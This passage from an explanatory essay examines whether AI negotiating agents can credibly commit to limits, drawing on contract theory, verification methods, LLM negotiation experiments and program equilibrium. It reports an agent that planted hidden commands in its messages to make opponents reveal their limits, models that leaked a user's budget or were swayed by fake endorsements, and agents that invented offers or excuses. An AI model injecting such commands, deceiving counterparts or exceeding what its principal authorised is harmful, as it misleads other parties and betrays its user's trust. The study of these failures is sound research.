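| Hash | Once he opens the file | No | Reveals edits to the file, not to the agent | No | Almost free; mature |
| Secure hardware | If he also shows the code and prompt | Yes | If the program can't change the limit | No | Moderate; on sale, but whoever runs the model must cooperate |
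| Zero-knowledge proof | Can prove one fact and hide the rest | For each reply he proves | No | No | Cheap for a simple rule, very high for a large model; mostly research |
| Tests through an interface | Statistical evidence | No | No | No | Low; available if the buyer allows it |
| Certificate | Yes, without full disclosure | If the certifier monitors the agent | If the certifier controls changes | Only with a separate penalty | A professional fee; no established service |
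| Signed mandate | One agent's ceiling, if the seller sees it | Tied to the agent's key, not its model | The buyer can sign another | Helps to ensure payment, but not refusal | Low; early standard |

### Contracts that the principal can rewrite in secret

The weakest columns in the table are duration and follow-through. Economists have studied a version of this problem in which a principal shows the other side a contract, then secretly renegotiates it with her delegate.

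A published contract can influence a rival only if something makes it hard to rewrite. If the principal can rewrite it easily and secretly, the rival expects her to go back to the contract that suits her best, so he ignores the published one and the outcome is the same as with hidden contracts.

One such obstacle is that the delegate has to agree to the change. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied two principals who announce their delegates' contracts but can always renegotiate them secretly, before and after the delegates learn private facts about themselves. The announcements can still affect the other side, depending on whether the delegates' actions are strategic complements and on how the rival's actions directly affect the principal. Surprisingly, Caillaud and colleagues find that the possibility of renegotiation is crucial to this effect.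 A possible explanation is that a delegate can refuse a new contract and keep the announced one, so the announcement limits what the principal can get him to accept in secret.

Private information is another obstacle to renegotiation. Mathias Dewatripont's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) studies contracts that survive because their signers can't agree on a replacement. This could happen with Schelling's $5,000 bet, since the third party would release the buyer for a small payment only if it expected to collect nothing otherwise.

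Suppose the seller knows that the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, but the third party thinks there is a 90% chance that it is worth $25,000 to him. A buyer who valued it at $25,000 would pay $17,000, forfeit his $5,000 stake and still be $3,000 better off. The third party can therefore expect 90% of $5,000, or $4,500, by refusing to release the buyer. The real buyer gains less than $4,000 from the house at any price above $16,000, so he can't offer enough to be released. He stays bound because the third party thinks he would probably forfeit the stake, and the seller, who knows he wouldn't, has to settle for $16,000.

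Gerratana and Koçkesen (2015), in *Commitment without reputation*, work out how much commitment private information can preserve in games where the second mover can sign a contract with a third party before play. If the first mover can see the contract, the second mover gets the best result that any renegotiation-proof strategy allows. If the first mover can't see it, a range of outcomes is possible, as with Koçkesen and Ok's hidden contracts, but only those that rest on renegotiation-proof strategies. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, consider a principal who can't observe everything that happens in her delegate's game. Renegotiation again narrows the possible outcomes, but in many games a delegate can still credibly make threats that the principal would not carry out herself.

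Renegotiation also takes time. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001) models a seller who can hire an intermediary to bargain with a buyer. The intermediary may interrupt the talks to renegotiate his own contract with the seller. The loss from this delay is large enough to preserve part of the commitment, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough. Patience reduces the loss from the interruption, but it also reduces the loss from each round of bargaining, so the length of the interruption probably matters less than the fact that it happens.

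Bester and Sákovics also find that sellers gain less from delegation in markets where people can search for trading partners more efficiently. AI agents that can contact hundreds of sellers at once would presumably make search very efficient. This is a reason to expect smaller gains from tough delegates in ordinary retail than in the sale of an unusual house.

Most of the obstacles to changing a delegate's instructions in these models don't apply to an AI agent. It has no right to keep its old instructions, needs no payment to accept new ones, and has no money at stake that would make it suspicious of its user. The user can also rewrite the prompt in seconds without interrupting the talks. So a tough instruction that only the user controls is even less binding than a human delegate's contract.

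Swapping the model is nearly as easy, because it often only requires choosing another from a menu. It is somewhat riskier for the buyer, since a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. The provider can also update the model without asking him, so even an honest buyer can't promise on his own that it will stay the same.

The buyer can also leave the configuration untouched and contact the seller himself, or send a second agent with a limit of $18,000. Neither step changes the contract with the first agent, so making that contract impossible to renegotiate wouldn't prevent them. A human delegate might object to being bypassed. For example, an owner who gives an estate agent the exclusive right to sell her house typically owes the commission even if she finds the buyer herself. An AI agent earns no commission, but the company that runs it could.

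Such a company could therefore restore some of the missing obstacles. It could charge users who buy the same house outside the service, and delay any increase in a user's limit by 48 hours. The delay would help only against a seller who is in a hurry. The company would also need a reputation for making no exceptions, like the specialist firms Schelling imagined.

### A $16,000 limit and the reasons to doubt it

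Suppose the buyer's AI agent shows the seller its instructions, which include the $16,000 limit. She could doubt the limit for the following reasons.

| The seller's doubt | What would answer it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| These aren't the agent's real instructions | Attestation of the program and its prompt | The hardware could be compromised |
| A persuasive argument could talk the model out of its limit | Ordinary code that blocks any higher offer | Mistakes in the code |
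| The buyer will raise the limit next week | A program without an update function, or a host that refuses changes until a fixed date | He can abandon the agent |
| He will switch to another model | The same attestation, or a limit enforced outside the model | He can abandon the agent |
| He will step in himself | A penalty if he pays more than $16,000 for this house by any route | Someone has to detect it |
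| He will send a second agent, or a relative | The same penalty, extended to anyone acting for him | Hidden links between buyers |
| He will pay the difference under another name | A penalty that covers side payments | These are very hard to detect |
| The agent will agree and he won't pay | A deposit, a signed payment mandate or an enforceable contract | Delay and legal costs |

The technical methods deal fairly well with the first four doubts, which concern the agent. The other four concern the buyer and require something closer to Schelling's original bet. The buyer could place $5,000 in an account controlled by a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter. After six months the program returns the money, unless the land register shows that he or someone acting for him has bought the house for more than $16,000. Unlike a human third party, the program can't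 be bribed by the seller to release the buyer from the bet.

The $5,000 must not go to her if he breaks the rule, because she could then promise to give it back. Once he has made the deposit, he hardly needs the agent's limit, since he now has good reason to refuse $17,000 himself.

Detecting a violation is difficult because the seller would help to hide it. Once the agent has turned down $17,000, the seller and the buyer would both rather trade at that price than not at all. They could record a price of $16,000 for the house and another $1,000 for the curtains. So a penalty that depends on the seller complaining will not work. House sales at least leave a public record, unlike most purchases an AI agent makes.

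Better records would help with second agents in some cases. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, show that ordinary activity logs can't establish which grant of authority an agent was acting under. In their example, an agent with two separate assignments takes six logged actions in three workplace tools, and at least two ways of dividing the actions between the assignments fit the log equally well. Similarly, a log of a $17,500 offer from the buyer's agent might not show whether the agent made it under the $16,000 mandate or a different one.

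Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that labels each action, as it happens, with the assignment behind it and records when an agent creates sub-agents. This would let an auditor check that a sub-agent inherited the $16,000 limit. The gateway doesn't reveal the buyer's intentions, and it can't record an agent he runs outside it. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover passing mandates from one shopping agent to another.

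Leskelä raises the more general worry that even a system others can inspect completely may have arranged something in its surroundings before the inspection began. For example, a buyer can truthfully show the seller everything about his agent without revealing that he asked his brother last week to call her if the talks fail.

The seller may also decline to look at the buyer's evidence. Leskelä argues that AI systems will find it easier to commit to mutually beneficial agreements than to threats, because verification usually takes some effort from both sides and the target of a threat has no reason to help. The seller has just as little reason to help verify the buyer's limit, even though it isn't a threat to harm her. The buyer therefore has reason to prefer simple evidence that she can hardly avoid seeing, such as a public deposit, over an attestation report that she would have to download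 and check.

### What the buyer gives away

Showing a configuration can reveal more than the limit. The instructions may mention that the buyer has to move by September, that he has already lost two other houses or that this one is worth $20,000 to him. If the limit is fixed, this may do little harm, because Schelling's seller knew what the house was worth to the buyer and still had to accept $16,000. If the buyer can still raise the limit, the seller has learned how much she could gain by holding out. He should fix the limit before he shows her anything, and keep such details in a separate file that the agent doesn't need.

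The developer may also object to showing the configuration, because the system prompt may contain trade secrets and because someone who has read an agent's full instructions can more easily design a message that manipulates it.

Showing even a firm limit can hurt the buyer if the limit is too high. Suppose a seller who knows nothing about him would ask for $17,000. A visible limit of $16,000 saves him $1,000 if she would rather sell at that price than keep the house. But if he gave his agent a limit of $19,000 to guard against mistakes, and she sees it, she may ask for $19,000. Showing a limit helps a buyer only when it is lower than the price he would otherwise expect to pay. Most spending limits that people set for their own protection are probably not that low, so AP2 helps most of its users by hiding these limits from merchants.

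A zero-knowledge proof does little to hide a buyer's limit from a seller who considers why the buyer chose that proof. Suppose the buyer proves that his limit is no higher than $17,000 without revealing the exact figure, hoping that the seller will imagine something lower. If his limit were $16,000, he would do better to prove that it was no higher than $16,000. The seller will therefore assume that the limit is close to $17,000.

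## Whether AI negotiators act on the preferences they are given

Suppose the seller in Schelling's house sale has proof that the buyer's agent runs on a particular model instructed never to pay more than $16,000. She still needs to know what the model will do when she refuses to sell for less than $17,000. If it often gives in, the instruction does little to commit the buyer, even though the seller can inspect it. Economists could mostly skip this question because they assumed that a delegate does whatever his contract makes most profitable for him. A language model earns nothing by following its instructions, and how it bargains depends on its training as well as its prompt.

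Ordinary code can enforce a price ceiling, but the buyer has to rely on the model for the rest of a tough negotiator's behaviour, such as patience or a low opening offer, because code can't easily produce it. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale.

### Telling an agent to be patient

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on large language models (LLMs). A seller's agent and a retailer's agent bargained over a number of units and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 and retailed for 60. The retailer's agent knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40, while the seller's agent knew only that both were equally likely. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and earned nothing if they failed to agree.

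The prompts gave each agent a patience figure, and both agents knew both figures. An agent with a figure of 0.9 kept 90% of its profit with each extra round of talks, and an agent with 0.4 kept only 40%. A patient agent loses less by holding out, so in theory it gets a better deal.

Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side chooses its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly when it sees the other's offers. This extends subgame-perfect equilibrium to games with private information. In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against copies of themselves.

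| Patience of buyer / seller | Buyer's share of the profit in equilibrium | Buyer's share in the experiment | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.4 | About 91% | 70.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.4 / 0.9 | About 13% | 40.2% | 99.3% |

The more patient side won a larger share, but swapping the two sides' patience figures moved the buyer's share by only about 31 percentage points, compared with 78 in equilibrium. With all nine models, the split was closer to half and half than in equilibrium.

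Patient agents rarely failed to reach a deal. The failure rate was highest, at 2%, when both agents had a patience figure of 0.9. An agent with a refusal threshold could fail far more often, because it has to turn down deals its principal would like, while a patient agent still gains from every profitable deal.

Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in buyers' shares to patience, but all the factors in that calculation together explain only about 15% of the total variation. Much of the rest presumably comes from chance and from differences between individual models. A counterpart who reads an agent's patience figure can therefore predict the average result of many negotiations much better than the result of one.

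The study also directly tests strategic delegation. A principal's real cost of delay need not match the figure in its agent's prompt, since AI agents can exchange offers in seconds while the principal's costs build up over days. Liang and Xu asked which prompted figure would earn a principal the most, given its real patience and a counterpart with a figure of 0.9. For sellers whose real figure was 0.7, a prompt of 0.9 earned the most with seven of the nine models. Those sellers gained from a delegate more patient than themselves, as the theory predicts when the other side knows the delegate's preferences.

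Buyers' results were less consistent. With a real figure of 0.7, only three models did best with the more patient prompt. With a real figure of 0.9, five models earned more when their prompt made them less patient than their principal. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 this way, when the two sides could make about 1,560 between them on average. One possible reason is that patient agents haggle for longer, and these models may not have won enough in the extra rounds to make up for the delay. Liang and Xu picked each model's best setting from the same negotiations they used to measure the gain, so new negotiations would probably show smaller gains.

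### Telling an agent to be aggressive

Most users would describe a tough negotiator in words. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) gave each agent one of six personalities or none, and had the agents haggle over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. The seller won a round by getting more than 50, and the buyer won by paying less than 50. They ran 1,737 rounds with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

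| Personality | Average price as seller | Rounds won as seller | Average price as buyer | Rounds won as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 56.0 | 65% | 46.4 | 63% |
| None | 47.5 | 33% | 51.0 | 48% |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 15% | 52.3 | 44% |

A competitive personality raised the seller's average price by more than 8, even though the seller's cost and the buyer's limit were only 20 apart. It didn't seem to make talks fail more often. A round counted as a draw if the talks failed or the price was exactly 50. About 4% of rounds with a competitive seller ended in a draw, compared with 9% for a seller without a personality, though the difference may partly reflect fewer even splits.

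A much larger experiment found a similar benefit from aggression within each deal. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then met in about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the prompts and from chance. (The published version grew to 182,812 negotiations, according to Liang and Xu.)

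Vaccaro and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.5, to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for dominance and for warmth. When they reached a deal, dominant agents claimed more for themselves, though in the lease and job negotiations the two sides created less value in total. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal. Warm agents reached deals more often but claimed less in each one. In the lease and job negotiations, they still claimed more overall because so many more of their negotiations ended in a deal.

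The later abstract of *Advancing AI Negotiations* qualifies the result on failed deals by reporting that long conversations were strongly associated with impasses and that dominant agents tended to have longer conversations. Participants wrote their own prompts, and those who asked for dominance may also have written other things that affected the outcome, so these correlations don't show the effect of adding one instruction.

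In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), instructions to negotiate aggressively made no detectable difference. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then traded the employees' belongings in four parallel marketplaces without human involvement, completing 782 trades.

Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference in sale price was no longer significant. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more or less likely to sell an item. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a saving of about $3 an item, which would be substantial when the median price was $12. Anthropic also didn't assign the instructions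 at random, so people who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways.

Greedy instructions can do more damage when several parties have to agree. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which six agents negotiate over a construction project. A deal needs the support of at least five agents, including two with a veto. The paper confirmed that agents follow instructions to be greedy or to sabotage the talks, and that this makes the group's results worse. A saboteur tries to prevent any deal, however, so it is not a tough delegate in the usual sense.

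### The instruction or the model

A principal can also get better terms by using a stronger model. In Project Deal, Anthropic randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to each person in two of the marketplaces. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. People with Haiku mostly didn't notice they had done worse.

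Liang and Xu found the opposite ranking when they paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The buyer got 52.3% of the profit when GPT-5.2 was buying and 35.2% when it was selling, a difference of 17 percentage points. Instructions about patience moved the buyer's share by about 40 points in the same negotiations, more than twice as much as switching the two models did.

Anthropic's participants instructed their agents by describing a style of negotiating, while Liang and Xu changed the payoff each agent was supposed to maximise and told both agents about it. These results can't show whether the numerical payoffs, the disclosure or something else made Liang and Xu's instructions more effective.

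Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary of another study, describes agents as having "wildly different negotiation skills". Liang and Xu found that models from different companies also favour different sides, even when given the same prompts. When each model bargained against itself, buyers received about 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The order was the same when agents could exchange only numbers and when the prompts didn't mention patience.

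Results against a copy of the same model can mislead, however, because the split depends on the model's skill as both buyer and seller. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer took 91% of the profit, but Qwen3-Max was also a very weak seller against the strongest OpenAI and Google models, keeping only 27%. Gemini 3 Pro split the profit almost evenly with itself but took 67% as a buyer against the other two.

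*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also reports that models favour buyers or sellers whatever the scenario, and that GPT-4o-mini consistently favours buyers. But in Liang and Xu's experiment, the same model gave buyers only 40% of the profit. Knowing which model it faces can therefore help a counterpart predict how that model will bargain, but only if the evidence about the model comes from a similar negotiation.

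### Keeping to a limit

Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose money. In the main block, each company's strongest model always obeyed, and the middle-tier models disobeyed in 0.6% of negotiations. In the weakest tier, 19.2% of negotiations ended with an agent accepting a loss. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20% for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only reasoning model of the three, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers.

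Most of these failures look like mistakes in arithmetic. In 79% of the cases that Liang and Xu classified, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from selling the goods. The buyer has to estimate uncertain demand to work out those earnings, whereas an agent with a $16,000 limit only has to compare the price with the limit. The weak models would probably do better with such a limit.

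The strongest models did not fail in any of 720 negotiations, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%. When Liang and Xu paired these models with each other in another 1,440 negotiations, three ended in a loss, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. A seller who reads such an agent's limit can rely on that limit in most sales, but a company that negotiates thousands of contracts should still have ordinary code check each one.

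Older models could fail even when the task required no complicated arithmetic. In Jeon and colleagues' game, sellers running on Gemini 1.5 Flash got an average price of 40.07. They won 16 rounds at prices above 50, so their losing rounds must have averaged less than 40. If their cost was always 40, as in the published example, these agents often sold at a loss.

None of these failures required a counterpart who knew how to manipulate a model, but one entry in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition was designed to do so. It hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they would accept. Whenever an opponent then proposed worse terms than those it had revealed it would accept, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" This agent claimed more value than any other in the competition, but its opponents gave it some of the lowest ratings. Its author worked for a company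 that sells AI negotiation services.

The trick worked on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but more recent models can also give away too much. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents share and rely on only the information their principal has authorised. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. When giving financial advice, it changed its recommendations in response to fake endorsements and claims of urgency, even though it had the user's real constraints. So even a frontier model can exceed its principal's authorisation simply by answering the other side's questions too helpfully.

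The software around a model can also disclose private information by accident. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that most of the apparent leaks in their experiment happened when a model failed to mark which part of its reply was public, and the program then sent the model's private notes to the other agents. Testing the model alone wouldn't have revealed this problem.

Some agents also make things up. *LLM Rationalis?* describes models that invented alternative offers to strengthen their position, and in Project Deal an agent claimed to have been busy moving house. A seller therefore shouldn't treat an agent's stated limit as evidence of the limit in its configuration.

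### What training adds to the instructions

An LLM can have tendencies that its user didn't choose. Liang and Xu cite research by Kirshner and colleagues, who found that LLM agents are more inclined to reach agreement than people are. This tendency could make an agent less likely to follow an instruction to walk away from a good deal. It could also explain why the models in Liang and Xu's own study split the profit more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. However, they caution against attributing this to a common effect of training, since models from different companies favour different sides.

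The same tendencies can benefit the other side. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let 243 people use a delegate based on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three-person trading games. Its proposals raised the gains of people who weren't using AI by 21.6%.

A description of an agent's role can even override its stated payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 policy scenarios. The study used four fairly small open-weight models. In 12 of the scenarios, the payoffs made it a Nash equilibrium for the industrialist to pollute and the others not to stop it.

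When the prompts described each role's motivations, the agents almost never reached this equilibrium, even with a complete table of payoffs. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad removed the descriptions and showed the table, the two Qwen models reached it 65% to 90% of the time, but the Llama and Mistral models still didn't reach it. The agents made single decisions rather than negotiating, and larger models may follow payoffs more closely.

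The result suggests that a counterpart who reads only part of an agent's configuration could badly mispredict what the agent will do. A buyer might show the seller the line that rewards the agent for every dollar below $16,000 but not the line that describes it as a considerate neighbour who wants everyone to be happy, and the second line could affect the agent's behaviour more. Even a seller who reads all the instructions may be unable to predict the agent, because different models responded differently to the same instructions.

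Training can also make a model better at protecting its principal. Huang and colleagues trained several small models against another model that tried to infer the user's private information from their replies. After training, the 8-billion-parameter models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less in single replies and became somewhat better at their tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, one of these models, had a leakage score of 37% before training. These habits are in the weights, so a user can't remove them by editing a prompt, but a counterpart would have to test the model to discover them.

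### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a tough instruction helps an AI agent more when the other side can read it. Such a test would have to compare tough and neutral instructions, both when disclosed and when hidden.

Liang and Xu always told both agents how patient each side was, and they call the case where a counterpart doesn't know this "untested". Jeon and colleagues' agents had to guess each other's personality from the conversation. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, participants wrote private prompts. Anthropic describes no step in which one agent saw another's instructions. Manoranjan and Gaikwad did vary whether payoffs were visible, but to the agents themselves.

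Jeon and colleagues' competitive sellers did well even though nobody could read their instructions. This is consistent with Katz, whose result concerns rivals who can't react to a hidden contract, because a counterpart in a conversation of several turns can react to the agent's offers and tone. The counterpart may also give way too easily. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that opening offers and a tendency to accommodate shape negotiations between LLM agents more than any long-term plan does. A high opening price may therefore work against such counterparts without any commitment behind it.

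A simple experiment could separate these effects. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, and both agents know this. They name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's agent gets either a neutral instruction to pay up to 60 or a tough one to pay no more than 45. The seller's agent either reads this instruction or knows only that the buyer has given one. If agents with neutral instructions tend to settle on 50, the theory predicts roughly the following.

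| | Seller's agent can't read the instruction | Seller's agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral instruction** | A price of about 50 | A price of about 50 |
| **Tough instruction** | The seller still asks for about 50, so most deals fail | A price of about 45 |

The seller's agent must be told in every version that the item is worth 60 to the buyer. Otherwise, reading the neutral instruction would also reveal that value, and the experiment could not separate the effect of commitment from the effect of disclosing the buyer's value.

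Researchers could then repeat all four versions with ten rounds of offers. If the tough but hidden instruction does much better in the longer talks, the seller's agent is learning from refusals. They could add a version in which the seller's agent reads the tough instruction but knows that the buyer can still change it. The theory predicts little benefit from the instruction in that case. They would also need to use weak and strong models on both sides and record how often the buyer's agent breaks its limit of 45. This is feasible, since an experiment the size of Liang and Xu's would allow more than 2,000 negotiations for each of the four basic versions.

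The prediction could still fail because of the seller's agent. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, LLM agents often work out the other side's preferences early and accurately but don't reliably use this knowledge when they bargain. Before bargaining begins, researchers should therefore ask the seller's agent to state the highest price the buyer's agent will accept. If it answers 45 and then asks for 50, the buyer's commitment failed even though the seller's agent saw and understood it.

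## Delegates that respond to each other's configuration

In Fershtman and Judd's quantity game, visible contracts led the two owners into a prisoner's dilemma, but other visible contracts can have the opposite effect. In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game played through delegates. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. They demonstrated this with a Cournot duopoly, the same kind of market as in Fershtman and Judd's game.

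### A manager with a profit target

With the earlier demand and costs (a price of 100 minus total output and a unit cost of 40), the two firms earn the most together when they make 30 units in total. If each makes 15, the price is 70 and each owner earns 450. Managers who maximise profit can't keep to this, because either could earn about 506 by making 22.5 units instead.

A contract with a profit target removes the temptation to expand output. If a manager's pay rises with his firm's profit only up to 450, he gains nothing by increasing output from 15 units to 22.5.

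If the second owner uses this contract, the first can't earn more than 450, whatever contract she chooses. The second manager earns his target of 450 whenever he can, and because the two firms can't earn more than 900 together, that leaves her at most 450. She could instead have her manager produce so much that the second manager can't reach 450, but then the second manager would maximise profit, and the most she can earn against a profit-maximiser is the Stackelberg leader's 450. So she may as well use the target contract too.

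When both managers have target contracts, 20 units each is also a Nash equilibrium between them, because a manager whose rival makes 20 can't reach 450 and gets closest by making 20 himself. But only 15 units each pays both managers in full, so the owners can count on that outcome if each manager expects the other to aim for full pay when both can earn it.

This contract supports only an even split. If a split gave one owner 400 and the other 500, the first would rather have her manager act as the leader and earn 450. An uneven split would need a contract that makes a manager do something harsher, such as flooding the market, when he can't reach his target.

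Open renegotiation can also help owners find a better commitment, although secret renegotiation weakens one. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies owners who can revise visible contracts before the contracts become common knowledge. These owners can coordinate on any market equilibrium that gives them at least what they would earn from ordinary strategic delegation, including the one with the highest joint profit.

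### A lawyer who checks the other lawyer

Unlike a profit target, a conditional commitment depends on what the other side has committed to. Ordinary legal contracts work this way, since each party promises to perform only if the other signs.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) gives the example of a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that spouse gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each can act alone or hire a tough or flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. In the table, the wife's payoff comes first.

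| | He hires a flexible lawyer | He hires a tough lawyer | He cooperates himself | He is aggressive himself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She hires a flexible lawyer** | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| **She hires a tough lawyer** | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| **She cooperates herself** | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
| **She is aggressive herself** | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

The flexible lawyer gets her at least as much as any other choice, whatever he does. The same is true for him, so both can hire flexible lawyers and get 2 each. If either switches to a tough lawyer, the other's lawyer turns aggressive, which removes the gain from being aggressive. Two tough lawyers are also a Nash equilibrium, because anyone facing a tough lawyer gets at most 1 and so can't gain by changing their own.

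### Programs that read each other

Software can check much more than whether the other side is flexible or tough. *Program equilibrium* recounts that in 1988 Howard published a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when given an exact copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz built a theory on a similar idea. Each player submits a program, the programs read each other's code, and each then picks an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between such programs, so neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

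Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the divorce example, and each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects (takes the aggressive action). The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits any other program faces one that defects, so she gets 1 at best. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and each would do better by defecting if the other's action were fixed.

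The copies have to match exactly. If one programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Two companies that each write their own software would almost never submit identical files.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation contains another simulation until one of them cooperates unconditionally, which takes about 100 levels on average. Each simulation copies the cooperation of the one inside it, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects would earn only 1.02 on average against this one. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the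 strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use the example of DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it, because its proof system proves only true statements.

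Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, as Andrew Critch and two colleagues showed in 2022. This isn't obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that the two copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that they cooperate.

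A program's default action strongly affects the outcome. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot both defect, by the same argument with the actions swapped. Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the two actions turns each program into the other, so they must choose opposite actions. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it must be the one that defects.

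None of this works yet for real delegates. The proof search is finite but far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs would do instead of running them. But no one can prove such statements about a language model's weights. A short program outside the model that decides which offers to accept would be a better candidate.

### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

Kalai and colleagues studied what players can achieve with conditional commitments of every kind and proved what they call a commitment folk theorem, after a well-known result about repeated games. For any two-player game with finitely many strategies, there is a set of commitment devices that lets the players reach every feasible and individually rational payoff in equilibrium. A payoff is feasible if some mix of the game's outcomes produces it, and individually rational if each player gets at least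 the amount the other player could limit her to. The commitments are voluntary, so each player can decline to use a device and play the original game.

Some of these payoffs require the players to take turns, which they can't do in a game they play once. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm gets 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter, and nothing if it stays out. The fair solution is to toss a coin and let the winner enter, which gives each firm 5 on average. If the firms' programs could only randomise independently, the most they could both get on average is about 2.78, because sometimes both would enter and sometimes neither would.

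The devices therefore run a lottery that neither side can rig. Each player submits a plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the plans match, the devices can add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The first firm enters if the result is below 0.5; otherwise, the second does. As long as one player's number is truly random, the other can't improve her chances by picking a particular number. If the plans don't match, each device punishes the other player.

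The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't predict it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, because no other program earns more than 1 against either. There are also very unequal equilibria. Suppose both programs cooperate half the time, and the rest of the time hers cooperates while his defects. She gets 1 on average and he gets 2.5. She can't gain by submitting another program, because his would then defect and she would get at most 1.

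In Schelling's house sale, the buyer and the seller could both send programs that accept $18,000 if the other's program does and otherwise refuse to trade. But they could equally well do this with $16,100 or $19,900. If the two programs are set to different prices, the sale fails, even though each side can read the other's code. Research on safe Pareto improvements looks for ways to make such clashes less harmful.

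The players therefore still need a reason to expect the same deal, such as a standard program that most people use. Whoever writes that program may decide how it divides the gains.

### Rules that refer to each other in a circle

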